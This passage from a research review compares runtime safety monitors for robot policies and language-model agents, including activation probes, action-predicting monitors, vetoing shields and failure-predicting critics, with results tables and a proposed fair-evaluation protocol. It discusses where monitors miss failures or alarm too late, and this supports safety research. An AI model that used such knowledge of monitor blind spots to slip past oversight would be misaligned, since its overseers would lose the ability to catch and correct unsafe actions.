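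When a veto succeeds, its lead time also can't be measured, because there is no violation to count back from. The 14-step lead reported earlier for the latent safety filter, for instance, came from a recorded failure. The violations that still occur in a shielded trial are the ones the shield missed or caught too late, so lead times calculated from them would be misleadingly short.

### The closest direct comparison

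*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The paper evaluates probes alongside a monitor that predicts the effects of proposed actions, using the same recorded robot runs for both. The monitor raises alarms but doesn't veto actions, so it is not a complete shield.

ReAP has two branches, a detector and a predictor. The detector scores the current camera images for signs of failure. The predictor takes the same images and the proposed movements, predicts the detector's internal representation after those movements, and scores it with the detector's final layer. ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. The probes came from SAFE, an earlier method by Gu and colleagues that trains small networks on a robot policy's internal activations.

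The main tests used OpenVLA and π0, two networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements, on simulated household tasks. A language model estimated when each failure began. The table averages the results over five false-alarm limits, from 5% to 25%. The lead times are converted from fractions of a 535-step run, and the false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection figures.

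| Robot policy | Monitor | Failures detected | Average lead, in steps | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 61 of 75 | 43 | 27% |
| OpenVLA | SAFE probe | 37 of 75 | −27 | 12% |
| π0 | ReAP | 47 of 60 | 24 | 5% |
| π0 | SAFE probe | 51 of 60 | −10 | 11% |

On average, ReAP's alarms came before the estimated onset and the probe's came after it. But on OpenVLA, ReAP raised more than twice as many false alarms, which could account for some of its longer lead. Each of its branches had a threshold set to use the full false-alarm budget, so the combined monitor could exceed that budget. The π0 result is stronger evidence because ReAP had the longer lead and fewer false alarms, though it also missed more failures. If a missed failure counts as an alarm at the end of the run, the probe's average alarm was slightly earlier.

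Simulation contributed little of this lead. On OpenVLA, the predictor looked only one step ahead, so the 43-step lead must come mainly from the risk score, which Liu and colleagues trained to rise steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end. This makes the score work somewhat like a value function. Across four test settings, the detector's average alarm came only 0.5% to 4.4% of a run's length later without the predictor than with it, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs or smaller. On π0, increasing the horizon from 10 to 30 steps made the average alarm slightly later.

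The predictor seems to use the proposed action. When Liu and colleagues gave it movements from a different run of the same task, its combined score for accuracy and earliness fell from 0.683 to 0.618. When they trained it with all movements set to zero, the score fell to 0.520. The second drop is hard to interpret because the detector scored 0.671 without receiving any actions, and the predictor could have come close to that by leaving the current representation unchanged.

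Training labels affected timing much more than the horizon did. When every step of a failed run was labeled 1, the SAFE probe's alarm on OpenVLA came, on average, 92.5% of the way through the run. With the steadily rising labels and the same activations, it came at 64.1%. A late alarm may therefore reflect how researchers trained the probe rather than what the network represents.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also compared predicted states with SAFE probes on the same robot runs, but it measured accuracy, not lead time. Its best monitor had a higher AUROC than the best SAFE probe on two of three benchmarks, by 0.02 and 0.04, and a slightly lower one on the third. It also had higher balanced accuracy on all three. The monitor and the probe used different types of classifier, though. When both methods used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the probe had the higher AUROC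 on two of the three benchmarks, so the monitor's advantage may come partly from the classifier rather than from the world model.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would run both monitors on one agent and compare their alarms for the same violations:

1. Run a fixed agent without protection in a simulator, and save the state at every step.
2. Log both monitors' alarms without acting on them. Time each alarm from when its calculation finishes, so that a slow rollout counts against the shield.
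3. For each violation, go back through the saved states and let the backup policy take over from each one. This identifies the last state from which it can still prevent the violation.
4. Use separate safe episodes to set both thresholds to the same false-alarm budget per episode.
5. On new episodes, measure how often each monitor's first alarm comes in time for the backup policy to act.

The last measure counts missed violations as failures, so a monitor cannot score well by detecting only a few easy cases very early. Warning earlier than necessary does not improve the score either. Where a missed violation would be worse than a false alarm, the test could instead hold constant the share of violations missed, an option in De Negri and colleagues' protocol.

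The comparison also needs simple controls. Random alarms would show how much of the lead time comes from chance, and a rule based only on elapsed time would show how much comes from the length of the episode. A third control would apply the shield's classifier to the present state without any rollout, to test whether simulation makes the warnings earlier.

A veto that looks like a false alarm because the logged episode ended safely may still be justified, for example if the action had a 30% chance of causing a crash. Replaying the action, as is done with latent shields, would separate justified vetoes from real false alarms.

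Logging without intervening is acceptable only where failures do little damage. Liu and colleagues did this with a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. ReAP's combined score was better than the SAFE probe's on the plates and cubes, and slightly worse on the cloth. The probe test suggested earlier for Sokoban could also include a shield, because an exact simulator can restart from any position.

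### Why accurate prediction may not prevent failure

A logged alarm can come in time and still be useless if acting on it does more harm than good. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied this with a critic, a small language model trained to predict whether an agent would fail its task. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

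They tested three agents on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with the best of four types of intervention in each case. The perfect-prediction column estimates the result if the system had intervened only in runs that would otherwise have failed.

| Agent | HotPotQA, no critic | HotPotQA, with critic | HotPotQA, perfect prediction | ALFWorld, no critic | ALFWorld, with critic |
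|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 64.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 68.0 | 16.1 | 16.6 |

On HotPotQA, the critic helped none of the agents and lowered MiniMax's performance by more than 25 percentage points. Even perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points, because the agents rarely recovered after an intervention.

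Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three rates. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, which implied a gain, and the larger test found one. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deployment, but the estimate of *d* in this one rests on few cases because few tasks succeeded.

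Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After losing a correct answer this way, the agent often switched to an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions.

They also ran the control that was missing from the tests of predictive guardrails, which was to intervene at random, at the same rate as the critic. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 57% without intervention, 51% with the critic and 49% with random interventions. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent, rather than from interrupting it at the wrong moment.

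The result applies less directly to shields with a tested backup policy, because in these experiments the agent had to correct itself, as it does with SafePred. A backup policy that works whenever the alarm comes in time has a much higher *r*. Preventing a violation may also be worth losing several tasks. If a violation is *V* times as bad as a lost task, a shield is worthwhile when *prV* > (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is now the share of runs with a violation. With *p* = 1%, *r* = 50% and *d* = 5%, a violation would have to be about ten times as bad as a lost task.

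### Using a probe to decide when to simulate

As in the cascades described earlier, a probe could score every action and start a rollout only when the score is high. Zhang and colleagues measured about 184 milliseconds for each of Foresight's checks and less than 0.2 milliseconds for a SAFE probe, not counting the policy's own computation. If the probe sent one action in ten to the world model, the average check would take about 18 milliseconds. The system would still need time for a full rollout whenever the probe raised an alarm, so the longest delay would not change.

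The probe's threshold can be much looser than if it vetoed actions itself, because a false alarm only triggers an extra simulation. For example, Gao's last-token probe at its looser threshold probably has too many false alarms for stopping the agent, but an acceptable number for starting a simulation. However, that probe missed nearly half the unsafe cases, which a shield behind it would never check. If the probe flags 90% of dangerous actions and the shield recognises 80% of those, the system stops only 72%.

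Requiring two monitors to agree can also delay the alarm. When Liu and colleagues required both of ReAP's branches to cross their thresholds instead of either one, the average alarm came later by 9 to 20% of the run's length across the four settings. This average counts each missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. A looser threshold for the first monitor should reduce the delay.

A shield's long horizon would be wasted if the probe that starts its rollouts detected only imminent failure. In Atari Bowling, a probe that reacted only as the ball neared the pins would start the rollout too late. It would be better to train the probe to detect actions that are hard to undo, whether or not they look likely to fail.

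In Sokoban, a shield could begin checking a planned push while the network is still computing, which would give a slow simulation more time to finish. If the plan changed, the shield would have to discard the result and check the new push.
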